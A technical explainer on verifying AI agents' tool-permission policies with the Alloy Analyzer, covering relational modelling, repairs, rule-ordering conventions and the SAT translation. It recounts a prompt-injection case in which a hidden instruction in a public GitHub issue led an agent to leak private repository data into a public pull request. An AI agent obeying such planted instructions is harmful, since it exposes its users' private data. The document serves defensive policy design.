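# Checking AI agents' tool permissions with the Alloy Analyzer: which properties finite scopes can verify

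## Tool permissions for AI agents and the idea of model finding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses tool calls and acts on their results. A tool call is a request to run one named operation on given data, such as reading a file or sending an email. A permission policy is the set of rules for which tool calls the agent may make. The Alloy Analyzer is a free program that can check such a policy. A person writes the rules in Alloy, a language based on logic, states a property that the rules should guarantee, and limits the number of agents, tools and other objects to consider. The Analyzer then looks for a case within that limit in which every rule holds but the property fails.

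### The agent's loop and the common interface to tools

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its agent software as a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then answers with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the calls and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass.

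Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. In their survey *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that this breaks the assumption that trusted code fixes the set of requests a program will ever make, which underlies sixty years of access control. An agent composes its requests as it goes. When the program blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A gap in the policy therefore matters more than it would with a fixed program, because the model may find the gap while looking for another way to finish its task.

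The tools are usually part of other programs, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common interface to them. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had described it in a security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), as the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The agent's program contains an MCP client, which requests a list of tools from a server and gives the model their names, descriptions and expected inputs. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

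The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change, so an administrator's permission policy must handle tools added after it was written. The specification also requires clients to treat a server's annotations about its own tools, such as a read-only label, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. In announcing it, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This version drops sessions, so each request travels on its own. The request carries the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway between client and server authorize the call without reading its body. To enforce a rule about two successive calls, however, the gateway must keep its own record of the first. *A First Measurement Study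 on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which exposed their tools without any authentication.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor is the component outside the model that checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. The US standards agency NIST sets three requirements for it, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces: it must be tamperproof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. A tool like Alloy can help with the last requirement, because a short set of rules can be analyzed.

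Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor of this kind. Users write rules that allow a call, deny it, or ask a person. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides. Docker's *Permissions*, the corresponding rules in its agent software, offer the same three outcomes but in the order deny, allow, ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule therefore waits for a person in Claude Code but runs immediately under Docker's order. The same rules can thus produce different policies in the two systems, and someone reading only the rules could not tell.

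Asking a person for approval also works less well in practice than in theory. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that people get used to frequent prompts and tire of them, and that many developers let their agents act with little oversight.

### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how individually harmless tools can combine into a leak. Their report, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), concerns the official MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. For the demonstration, they set up one public repository and several private ones. On the public one they posted an issue (a bug report that any visitor may file) containing hidden instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked an agent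 running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

The agent read the malicious issue, followed its instructions, read the private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The published text included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. Invariant Labs used Claude Desktop, which asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

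Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code, and every tool in the demonstration was trustworthy. The NSA, discussing the same server, blames the blanket access that a user grants across private and public repositories. It describes malicious or compromised tools as the culprits, but the demonstrated attack worked without either. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributed the danger to the combination of three abilities, all of which this attack needs: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

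The remedy that Invariant Labs proposed is also a rule about pairs of calls. Once an agent has acted on one repository, it may not act on a different one in the same session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked legitimate work that spans two repositories. GitHub (2025) took a narrower step in August of that year and began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Because a salary is not a credential, this scanning would not be expected to stop one from leaking.

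Testing the permissions beforehand, one request at a time, would not have revealed the fault. It is sensible to let the agent read issues on the owner's public repository, read the owner's private files and open a pull request, so all three tests would pass. The fault lies in the sequence of calls. An agent with 40 tools has 40 single calls to test but 59,280 ordered sequences of three different tools, even ignoring the data each call takes. Doshi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's risks stem less from individual calls than from how tools, data flows and contexts combine.

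The same thing happens with several agents. In another survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. The main agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user gets two items.

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research on agent permissions into four families: writing policies or deriving them from the task, tracking who acts on whose behalf, checking actions as they happen, and controlling where data flows afterwards. They find useful mechanisms in each family but worry most about what happens between them, since permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone. Wei and Xiong reach a similar conclusion. They propose a model with five layers of control, map 55 recent systems onto it, and find strong work in every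 layer but no system that covers all five. That gap partly reflects how they chose the layers. Still, both surveys find problems in how controls combine, and model finding can search such combinations.

### What model finding is

Suppose an administrator groups tool grants into bundles and assigns the bundles to agents. She has checked that no bundle allows an agent to both read private data and publish externally, a rule called the bundle policy here. Each bundle is safe alone, but combinations of bundles may not be. With ten bundles, a single agent can hold any of 1,024 combinations, and five agents can hold them in about 10<sup>15</sup> ways.

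To have a machine answer the question, the administrator writes her rules in first-order logic, which combines "for every" and "there is" with "and", "or" and "not". One rule is that, for every bundle, if there is a tool in it that reads private data, then there is no tool in it that publishes. She records who has what in relations, which are tables whose rows link objects. In the bundle policy, one table links agents to the bundles they hold, and another links bundles to the tools they grant.

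An instance is a way of filling in all the tables that satisfies every stated constraint. A counterexample is an instance that violates the property being checked, here that no agent can both read private data and publish. The bundle policy has a very small one:

- The first bundle grants only a tool that reads private files.
- The second bundle grants only a tool that publishes.
- One agent holds both bundles.

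Each bundle passes the administrator's inspection, and the agent has the two abilities that leaked the salary in the GitHub case.

Model finding is the automatic search for models, also called instances. In logic, a model is a structure that makes a set of sentences true; the term is unrelated to language models. According to the Alloy project, the Analyzer checks whether a system guarantees a property by negating the property and searching for a structure in which the system's description is true and the property is false. Any such structure is a counterexample. Alloy can also generate sample structures that satisfy the constraints, without checking a property. This helps catch policies that are too strict. For example, a policy that accidentally forbids every tool call will pass any check for leaks, but the Analyzer will find no sample in which an agent does some work.

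No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some structure of any size makes it false. The user therefore limits the search by setting a scope, the greatest number of objects of each kind that the Analyzer considers. With a scope of five, the table of agents and bundles has 25 possible rows, each present or absent, so there are about 33 million ways to fill it. Five such tables can be filled in about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> ways, a finite number but far too many to list.

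The Analyzer instead translates the problem into SAT (satisfiability), the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. For example, "(*a* or *b*) and not *a*" is true when *a* is false and *b* is true. Each possible row of a table becomes one variable. Programs that solve SAT problems can rule out huge groups of choices at once. No known method is fast on every formula, but these programs solve many that arise in practice quickly.

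### How it differs from testing, model checking and proof

A test covers only the configuration and request that someone thought to try. In model finding, a person writes the rules and the property, and the tool searches for a configuration that follows the rules but violates the property. If it finds none, no violation exists within the scope, which a handful of tests could not establish.

Explicit-state model checking is also an exhaustive search. The checker starts from a given initial state, follows every possible step, and visits each state it can reach. It works well when a few simple components run side by side and an error appears only after a long series of steps. Permission policies tend to be difficult because there are so many possibilities for who holds what at the outset. There are 2<sup>*n*×*n*</sup> ways to link *n* objects to one another, about 33 million for five objects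 and 69 billion for six, and an explicit search would have to start from each of them. Alloy handles such configurations easily, but its analyses usually cover only short sequences of steps.

Engineers can use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that a policy is safe for any number of agents. This has traditionally taken far more human work than writing the policy. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the property may be false or the argument may be missing a step, and the assistant does not by itself produce a case that violates the property.

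### Alloy's origin and current version

Daniel Jackson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the first version of Alloy in 1997. According to *About Alloy*, part of the online textbook Practical Alloy, the language was initially used mainly to describe software structures. Its style of description draws heavily on Z, an older notation that specifies software with sets and relations. Model checkers inspired the goal of a tool that returns counterexamples at the push of a button. Since version 4, a separate engine called Kodkod has translated Alloy models to SAT. Alloy 6 added state that changes over time and a temporal logic for stating that something always holds or eventually happens.

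Alloy's latest listed release is 6.2.0, dated 9 January 2025, and the software catalogue Homebrew's *alloy-analyzer* page still gave it as the stable version in August 2026. AlloyTools' *Alloy 6.2.0 released!* highlights a new command-line interface as useful for automation. A company could use it to rerun its checks whenever someone edits a policy. Agent policies are a recent use for Alloy; Doshi and colleagues, for instance, built an Alloy model of an extended MCP.

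### The limit on the search

The purchasing agents show why the choice of scope matters. If the policy lets any number of agents buy one item each, and the property is that together they buy at most one, the Analyzer finds no violation with a scope of one agent but finds the double purchase with a scope of two. If the user instead authorizes ten items in total, a violation needs eleven agents, so a search with a scope of ten finds no violation, just as it would for a safe policy.

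Alloy's designers defend small scopes with the small scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most design errors show up in some small instance. This gives a reason to expect the search to find a typical error, but a particular policy could still have one that appears only in larger instances. A company may run thousands of agents over a list of tools that changes every week, while the Analyzer searches instances with at most five or ten of each. It therefore matters which of its results hold beyond that limit.

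## Writing a permission policy as relations

The bundle policy fits in about thirty lines of Alloy. It is defined in terms of agents, the bundles of grants they hold, tools, and resources. A resource here is anything a tool acts on, such as a file an agent reads or an email address it sends data to.

### Tools, resources and labels

```alloy
abstract sig Tool {}
one sig Read, Send extends Tool {}

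sig Resource {}
sig Confidential, External extends Resource {}
```

The keyword `sig` declares a signature, which is a kind of object. The individual objects are atoms, which have no internal structure, so a resource has no contents or file name, only links to other atoms. On the second line, `extends` makes Read and Send separate subsets of Tool, and `one` gives each exactly one atom. Because Tool is `abstract`, it has no other members. A real agent may have 40 tools, but this policy concerns only two powers, so Read stands for every tool that reads and Send for every tool that emails or publishes.

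Confidential and External are labels on data or destinations that rules can refer to. Both extend Resource, so no resource can have both labels, though some, such as a colleague's internal mailbox, may have neither. Practical Alloy's *Structural modeling*, which builds a model of a file system, first declares files and directories with the weaker keyword `in`, and the Analyzer produces an object that is both a file and a directory. Using `extends` prevents such overlaps, but a folder shared with a client may be both confidential and external, and this model excludes such folders.

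Someone also has to assign the labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server supply them for its tools and data. One possible value is "unsure", which can trigger a request for the user's confirmation. The bundle policy has no "unsure" value and treats every label as correct.

### Grants, bundles and denials

```alloy
sig Bundle {
  grants: Tool -> Resource
}

sig Agent {
  holds: set Bundle,
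  denied: Tool -> Resource
}
```

The lines inside the braces are fields, and each field is a relation, or table. The arrow forms pairs of a tool and a resource. Since every bundle has its own pairs, `grants` is a table with three columns for bundle, tool and resource. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control framework for agents that uses nearly the same pair. Each permission consists of a resource and an action, such as writing to the calendar for 2026. The framework is meant to replace all-or-nothing access, under which a user who wants the agent to add one calendar event must give it access to the whole calendar.

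The word `set` is a multiplicity, a limit on how many atoms a field may link to. It allows any number, while `one` means exactly one, `lone` zero or one, and `some` at least one. According to Alloy's language reference, *Lexical Issues*, a field like `holds` defaults to `one` if the writer omits the multiplicity. Omitting `set` in this model would hide the fault. Each agent would hold exactly one bundle, and since each bundle is safe alone, the Analyzer would find no violation.

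### What an agent may do

```alloy
fun may [a: Agent]: Tool -> Resource {
  a.holds.grants - a.denied
}
```

The keyword `fun` names an expression for reuse. This one gives the calls that agent `a` may make: everything its bundles grant, minus its denials. The dot is the join operator, which does most of the work in Alloy. It matches the last column of one table with the first column of the next, and drops the column that matched. Suppose the tables contain these rows:

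| Relation | Rows |
|---|---|
| `holds` | (Agent0, Bundle0), (Agent0, Bundle1) |
| `grants` | (Bundle0, Read, Confidential0), (Bundle1, Send, External0) |
| `denied` | none |

For Agent0, `a.holds` is the set of Bundle0 and Bundle1. Joining that set with `grants` keeps the rows that begin with either bundle and removes the bundle column, which leaves (Read, Confidential0) and (Send, External0). The join forms the union of the two bundles' grants without a loop. The minus sign is set difference, and here it removes nothing.

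Join works on single objects as well as sets because, as Practical Alloy's *A relational logic primer* explains, everything in Alloy is a relation. A set is a table with one column, and a single object is a table with one column and one row. If an agent holds no bundles, the join gives an empty table instead of an error, so the agent isn't allowed to do anything.

### The rule on bundles, the assertion and the counterexample

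The administrator's inspection of each bundle becomes a fact, a constraint that the Analyzer assumes in every instance:

```alloy
fact EachBundleSafe {
  no b: Bundle |
    some b.grants[Read] & Confidential and
    some b.grants[Send] & External
}
```

Square brackets are another way to write a join, so `b.grants[Read]` is the set of resources that bundle `b` lets an agent read. The symbol `&` gives the intersection of two sets, and `some` before a set means that the set is not empty. A statement that begins with `no b: Bundle` is true when no bundle meets the condition after the bar. Together, the lines mean that no bundle lets an agent both read a confidential resource and send to an external one.

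The property to check has the same shape but concerns agents:

```alloy
pred bothPowers [a: Agent] {
  some may[a][Read] & Confidential and
  some may[a][Send] & External
}

assert NoAgentHasBoth { no a: Agent | bothPowers[a] }

check NoAgentHasBoth for 3
```

A predicate, written `pred`, names a condition and has no effect until something uses it. An assertion is a statement that should follow from the facts.

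The attack in the GitHub case also needed malicious instructions, a condition this assertion leaves out. That makes the assertion stricter, which is useful because an agent with these two powers can leak data without an attacker. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

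The check fails. The smallest counterexample, shown in the table above, is one agent that holds a reading bundle and a sending bundle.

### The two commands, "run" and "check"

The `check` command searches for a violation, while `run` searches for an example. The Analyzer does nearly the same thing for both. With *F* for the facts, *D* for the limits in the declarations, *P* for a predicate and *A* for an assertion, Alloy gives the constraints to solve as:

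- `run`: *P* and *F* and *D*
- `check`: *F* and *D* and not *A*

An instance therefore shows that the useful behavior is possible if it comes from a `run` that looks for such behavior, and that the assertion fails if it comes from a `check`. The ending `for 3` limits the scope to at most three agents, three bundles and three resources. Three is also the default if the user gives no scope. The scope of Tool stays at two, because Read and Send have exactly one atom each. Alloy's *Commands* shows how to vary the limit by signature, as in `for 5 but 2 Agent`.

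Under the second formula, if the facts contradict one another, no instance satisfies *F*, so every check passes, whatever the assertion. Practical Alloy therefore advises following a successful check with a `run` and looking through a few of the instances. An empty command, `run {}`, is enough to reveal a contradiction, but any instance it finds may be trivial, with no agents.

### The repair

The administrator can repair the policy with a rule that denies external sends to any agent whose bundles allow a confidential read:

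```alloy
pred Repair {
  all a: Agent |
    some a.holds.grants[Read] & Confidential implies
      Send -> External in a.denied
}

check { Repair implies no a: Agent | bothPowers[a] } for 3
```

The quantifier `all` applies the condition to every agent. The arrow between two sets forms all possible pairs, so `Send -> External` pairs Send with each external resource, and `in` requires the agent's denials to include all of those pairs. The Analyzer now finds no violation, and for this assertion, checking a scope of three is enough to prove that it holds for systems of every size.

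The repair does not depend on the earlier fact, `EachBundleSafe`. It applies to the union of an agent's bundles, so it would protect an agent even if one bundle granted both powers. An administrator can confirm this by deleting `EachBundleSafe` and running the check again.

Alloy checks that the rule, if followed, prevents the bad combination. Some program must still add the denials it requires whenever an administrator assigns a bundle or changes a label.

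Adding `no a: Agent | bothPowers[a]` as a fact would be a useless repair. The check would pass because the Analyzer would be searching for an instance in which that statement is both true and false, and the administrator would learn nothing about how to configure the monitor. A useful repair must be a rule that the monitor can apply using information it has, such as an agent's bundles and the labels on resources.

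### Defaults and conflicts

The function `may` contains two decisions that are easy to miss. A call that no bundle grants is not allowed, which is default deny. A call that a bundle grants and a denial forbids is not allowed either, which is deny-overrides. Other systems decide differently. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, describe a policy by the set of situations in which it permits access, and show how each convention builds that set from the rules. Their formulas carry over to the bundle policy directly:

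| If no rule applies | If rules conflict | Calls the agent may make |
|---|---|---|
| deny | deny wins | `a.holds.grants - a.denied` |
| deny | allow wins | `a.holds.grants` |
| allow | deny wins | `(Tool -> Resource) - a.denied` |
| allow | allow wins | `((Tool -> Resource) - a.denied) + a.holds.grants` |

The repair works only under the convention in the first row. When allow wins, the denials that the repair adds cannot stop a call that a bundle grants. When the default is allow, an agent with no bundles may read everything and send anywhere, and the repair adds no denials for that agent because the repair's condition concerns bundles. So a rule that the Analyzer has verified under one convention can fail when an administrator copies it into a system that uses another.

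Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses the first convention for agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its remote tools, and AWS says the gateway blocks everything by default once an administrator attaches a policy to it. The policies are written in the Cedar language, where a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) expresses the same convention with quantifiers instead of sets: a policy grants a request if and only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it.

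Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, chose to allow tool calls by default in their defense system, SEAgent. One of its rules blocks highly sensitive personal data from flowing to the tool `send_email`. If an administrator later adds a tool that posts to a chat channel, this rule does not cover it, and SEAgent allows the call unless another rule matches. Default deny would block the new tool until someone granted permission to use it, but it would also block useful new tools until then.

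In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) allow an agent to use a tool only if the agent's role, the type of data, the remaining budget and several other checks all permit it. In Alloy, this is the intersection of the sets that each check allows, written with `&`.

### First-match order

In a first-match list, the position of a rule decides. Alloy has no built-in notion of position, but its library has a module that puts the atoms of a signature in order. The rules then become atoms themselves:

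```alloy
open util/ordering[Rule]

abstract sig Decision {}
one sig Allow, Deny extends Decision {}

sig Rule {
  covers: Tool -> Resource,
  decision: one Decision
}

pred allowed [t: Tool, r: Resource] {
  some x: Rule |
    x.decision = Allow and t -> r in x.covers and
    no y: prevs[x] | t -> r in y.covers
}
```

The expression `prevs[x]` is the set of rules before `x`. A call passes if some Allow rule covers it and no earlier rule does. If no rule covers it, the predicate is false, so this list also denies by default. The ordering module makes the number of rules exactly equal to the scope, but a rule that covers nothing has no effect, so the search still includes shorter lists.

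For a fixed list, Masoumzadeh and colleagues give a simpler method. It starts with the empty set and goes through the rules from last to first, adding what each Allow rule covers and subtracting what each Deny rule covers. If a list allows `aws s3 ls`, then denies all other `aws` commands, then allows everything else, the result is `(everything - aws) + s3ls`. `aws s3 ls` stays allowed because its rule comes first in the list.

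Claude Code can't express the same exception because it checks deny rules first. A broad denial of `aws` commands therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, as Anthropic warns. Rules checked by type can be modeled in Alloy without an ordering. If `allow`, `ask` and `deny` are the sets of calls that each list matches, the calls that Claude Code runs without a prompt are `allow - ask - deny`. Under Docker's order, they are `allow - deny`. The two systems treat the calls in `(allow & ask) - deny` differently.

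### Folders and other nested resources

Resources often contain other resources, and a grant on a folder usually covers the files inside. A field for the containing folder and one more operator can express this:

```alloy
sig Resource { parent: lone Resource }

fact NoCycles { no r: Resource | r in r.^parent }

fun reach [a: Agent]: Tool -> Resource {
  a.holds.grants.*(~parent) - a.denied.*(~parent)
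}
```

The operator `^` gives the transitive closure of a relation, which links two objects joined by a chain of one or more steps. For example, `r.^parent` is the set of all folders that contain `r`, directly or indirectly. The operator `*` also links each object to itself, and `~` reverses a relation, so `*(~parent)` links a folder to itself and everything below it. The function `reach` extends both grants and denials downward in this way. Relational logic adds transitive closure because first-order logic alone cannot express a chain of unlimited length.

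The fact that rules out cycles also needs the closure. Practical Alloy first ruled out only directories that directly contain themselves, and the Analyzer found a case where two directories contained each other.

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's framework, relies on such hierarchies, so permission for the year 2026 covers every month in it. The framework subtracts what each permission covers from the resources a call needs, and allows the call if nothing remains. In Alloy, this test is `need in have`. Some hierarchies are not trees, though. Sharma and Grossman's model of a credit card lets a user grant access to transactions by month or to the five most recent ones, so one transaction can fall under two grants. In Alloy, `parent` would then need the multiplicity `set` instead of `lone`.

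Nesting also breaks the current bundle policy. Suppose a single bundle grants Read on an unlabeled folder and Send to an external address, and the folder contains a confidential file. The bundle has no row that pairs Read with a confidential resource, so it satisfies `EachBundleSafe` and the repair does not apply. Yet an agent with only this bundle can read the file and send it out. Using the extended grants, `grants.*(~parent)`, in the fact, the repair and the assertion fixes this. Changing only the assertion would at least make the Analyzer produce the counterexample, but changing only the fact and the repair would leave the assertion checking the wrong set of calls.

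### Four kinds of question

So far the Analyzer has been free to invent any bundles that satisfy the facts. A company can also enter its own. It declares each real bundle and resource with `one sig`, marks Bundle as `abstract` so that there are no others, and fills in the grants:

```alloy
one sig Payroll extends Confidential {}
one sig FilesBundle extends Bundle {}
fact { FilesBundle.grants = Read -> Payroll }
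```

Either way, four kinds of question cover much of what an administrator wants to know. The formulas below use the version without nested folders.

**Forbidden access.** Can any agent do something that it must never be able to do?

```alloy
check { no a: Agent | bothPowers[a] }
```

This is the assertion from before, and a counterexample is an agent with too much power.

**Conflicting rules.** Does the policy both grant and deny the same call?

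```alloy
run { some a: Agent | some a.holds.grants & a.denied }
```

Deny-overrides settles such conflicts automatically, but *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* argues against relying on that alone. People rarely mean to permit and forbid the same action, so an overriding rule may hide a mistake that the policy's writer would want to know about. The paper recommends finding conflicts in advance. This is good advice when conflicts are accidental, but the repair creates some on purpose, since an agent with both bundles has external sends in both its grants and its denials. Subtracting `Send -> External` from the set in the formula leaves only conflicts that the repair doesn't explain, but it also hides any accidental conflicts over external sends. Checking for conflicts is also useful only with a company's own tables, because with free tables the Analyzer can always generate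 a pointless denial.

**A useful task that stays possible.** Can an agent still do its job under the repaired policy?

```alloy
run {
  Repair and some a: Agent |
    some may[a][Read] & Confidential and
    some may[a][Send] - External
}
```

Here the task is to read a confidential file and send something to a destination that is not external, such as a colleague's mailbox. The Analyzer finds an instance, so the repaired policy still allows this task. It would find none for an agent that must read confidential sales figures and send a summary to the press, because the policy forbids that combination. When the tables are left free, an instance shows only that some set of bundles would support the task. The company has to enter its own bundles to learn whether its agents can do it.

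Tripathi and colleagues also distinguish capability, which requires one course of action that reaches the goal, from reliability, which requires every step taken to obey the rules. Doshi and colleagues examined both in their Alloy model of a calendar agent. With their policies in force, the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

**The difference between two versions.** Which calls does a change to the policy add or remove? To compare the original policy with the repaired one, the administrator can write the repair as a second function that takes the external sends away directly:

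```alloy
fun mayNew [a: Agent]: Tool -> Resource {
  (some a.holds.grants[Read] & Confidential)
    implies may[a] - (Send -> External) else may[a]
}

run { some a: Agent | some may[a] - mayNew[a] }
```

Any instance contains a call that the old version allows and the new one does not. To look for calls that the change adds, she swaps the two functions. Here there are none, since `mayNew` only removes rows. If neither search can succeed, the versions are equivalent even if their rules look different. Masoumzadeh and colleagues give a small example with three conditions. One policy permits access if the first condition holds without the third, or the second without the third. The other permits access if the first or the second condition holds, and has a separate rule that denies access if the third holds. Both permit access in the same three of the eight possible situations.

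Comparing versions matters more when a policy changes without an administrator's involvement. Ji and colleagues describe how a SEAgent user who answers a prompt with "Always allow this pattern" adds an allow rule that takes priority from then on. Any earlier check then applies to a policy that is no longer in force.

The comparison also turns up a flaw in the repair. Some of the calls it removes were dangerous, but the administrator can ask for the others by adding `not bothPowers[a]` to the search:

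```alloy
run {
  some a: Agent |
    not bothPowers[a] and some may[a] - mayNew[a]
}
```

The Analyzer finds an agent that holds both bundles but already has a denial for the confidential file. The agent cannot read the file, so its external sends were harmless. The repair still removes them because it uses the bundles' grants without subtracting denials. Replacing `a.holds.grants[Read]` with `may[a][Read]` in `mayNew` fixes this. The new version still prevents any agent from having both powers, and it removes external sends only from agents that would otherwise have had both.

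## How the Alloy Analyzer reduces the question to SAT

The Alloy Analyzer translates models to SAT with Kodkod, an engine that Emina Torlak developed at MIT under Daniel Jackson. Torlak and Jackson's *Kodkod* (2007) divides the work into five steps: find the problem's symmetries, translate the problem into a Boolean (true-or-false) formula, add constraints that exploit the symmetries, convert the result to the form that SAT solvers read, and solve it. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, Kodkod turns them back into tables. *Pardinus*, by Macedo, Brunel and colleagues, extends Kodkod with temporal logic for models whose state changes over time. The bundle policy has no changing state yet, so the basic translation is enough.

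### The negated assertion and the bounds

For the bundle policy, the negated assertion is that some agent can both read a confidential resource and send to an external one. Kodkod replaces "some agent" with a Skolem constant, a new name for an agent whose value the solver chooses, so a counterexample identifies the offending agent. A constant works only when "some" is not inside an "every". In "for every agent there is a tool", the tool may differ from one agent to the next, so the replacement must be a Skolem function, which maps each agent to a tool.

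Kodkod also needs two bounds for every table: a lower bound listing the rows the table must contain, and an upper bound listing the rows it may contain. The Analyzer infers both from the scope and the declarations. Cunha (2019), in *Relational Model Finding*, calls inferring tight bounds the main issue in translating Alloy to Kodkod. Tight bounds matter because each unnecessary row in the upper bound adds a variable.

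The smallest scope at which the policy fails is one agent, two bundles and two resources. The table below gives the bounds for this scope and includes a new field, `delegates: set Agent`, for agents that hand tasks to one another. The assertion does not use this field yet.

| Table | Rows it must contain | Rows it may contain | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Agent` | none | 1 agent | 1 |
| `Bundle` | none | 2 bundles | 2 |
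| `Resource` | none | 2 resources | 2 |
| `Confidential`, `External` | none | 2 resources each | 4 |
| `Read`, `Send` | 1 tool each | the same tool | 0 |
| `holds` | none | 1 × 2 pairs | 2 |
| `grants` | none | 2 × 2 × 2 triples | 8 |
| `denied` | none | 1 × 2 × 2 triples | 4 |
| `delegates` | none | 1 × 1 pair | 1 |

The last column follows the rule in *A Constraint Solver for Software Engineering* (Torlak, 2009). A row in the lower bound is fixed as true, a row outside the upper bound is fixed as false, and each row in between gets its own variable. Torlak's small file system example has two possible directories, three possible files, a fixed root, and ten possible rows of directory contents, one of which is required. It therefore needs 2 + 3 + 0 + 9 = 14 variables.

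The bundle policy needs 24 variables in total. `Agent`, `Bundle` and `Resource` need variables because a scope is a maximum, so the solver must also determine which atoms exist. The Skolem constant adds one variable per possible agent, bringing the total to 25 in Kodkod's encoding.

With a scope of *n* for agents, bundles and resources, and the number of tools kept at two, the tables need 6*n*² + 5*n* variables. At *n* = 5, that is 175 variables, which allow about 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> assignments. The Skolem constant brings the total to 180 variables.

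The number of variables depends heavily on how much detail the model includes. With 40 tools instead of Read and Send, a scope of five would need 2,075 variables, because both `grants` and `denied` have a column for tools. Entering a company's real tables reduces the number. If the administrator fixes five bundles, their grants, and five resources with their labels, and the Analyzer turns all of this into exact bounds, the model with just Read and Send has only 105 variables left. These represent which agents exist, what they hold, what they are denied, and who delegates to whom.

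### From joins and quantifiers to "and" and "or"

Kodkod treats each table as a matrix of variables. To join two tables it multiplies their matrices, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Take the question of whether Agent0 may read Resource0, and name the variables as follows:

- `h0` and `h1`: Agent0 holds Bundle0, Agent0 holds Bundle1
- `g0` and `g1`: Bundle0 grants Read on Resource0, Bundle1 grants Read on Resource0
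- `d`: Agent0 has a denial for Read on Resource0

The expression `a.holds.grants - a.denied` then becomes, for this agent, tool and resource:

```
((h0 and g0) or (h1 and g1)) and not d
```

The join produces the part in the outer parentheses, and the set difference produces "and not d". Kodkod builds one such formula for every combination of agent, tool and resource. Intersecting the result with `Confidential` adds "and Resource0 is confidential", and putting `some` in front of a set joins the formulas for all its possible members with "or".

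The Analyzer removes quantifiers in the same way. A statement about every bundle becomes one copy per possible bundle, joined with "and", and each copy applies only if its bundle exists. A statement that some bundle has a property becomes copies joined with "or". This is possible only because the scope is finite, and the number of copies grows quickly when quantifiers are nested. A rule that quantifies over three agents needs 125 copies at a scope of five and 8,000 at a scope of twenty.

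Kodkod limits the formula's growth in two ways. It stores only the cells of a relation's table that can be true. With five agents, five bundles, five resources and two tools, there are 17 atoms, so a three-column table over all of them has 4,913 cells, but only 50 of those can be true in `grants`. Kodkod also stores each distinct subformula once. For example, the assertion and the repair can share one copy of the formula for what an agent's bundles grant.

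Torlak measured the effect by comparing Kodkod with Alloy 3, the version before Kodkod, on 30 benchmark problems. Alloy 3 ran out of time or memory on 11 of them. On the rest, Alloy 3 took 25 times as long as Kodkod on average to translate the problem, and the solver took about 9 times as long on the larger formulas it produced.

### Chains of delegation

Transitive closure needs more work, since a chain of delegation can have any length up to the number of agents. Kodkod computes it by repeated squaring. Let *M* be the matrix for `delegates`. Multiplying *M* by itself gives the pairs of agents connected by a chain of exactly two steps, so "*M* or *M* × *M*" covers chains of one or two steps. Applying the same operation to that result covers chains of up to four steps, and applying it again covers up to eight. Five agents need three rounds, because no chain has to be longer than five steps,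 even one that returns to the agent where it began.

Squaring takes far fewer rounds than adding one step at a time. For 100 agents, it takes seven. But each multiplication of two *n*-by-*n* matrices needs *n*³ "and" operations before any simplification. The next table shows how the parts of the problem grow if a rule uses the closure of `delegates`.

| Scope for agents, bundles and resources | Variables in the tables | Assignments | "And" operations for the closure |
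|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 54 |
| 5 | 175 | 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> | 375 |
| 10 | 650 | 5 × 10<sup>195</sup> | 4,000 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 4 × 10<sup>752</sup> | 40,000 |

Torlak names closure as one of the weak points, along with tables of many columns and deeply nested quantifiers. Her example is finding a route that visits every node of a graph once. Kodkod managed graphs of about 30 nodes and 100 edges, while IDP, a solver with built-in support for inductive definitions, handled 200 nodes and 1,800 edges in under a second.

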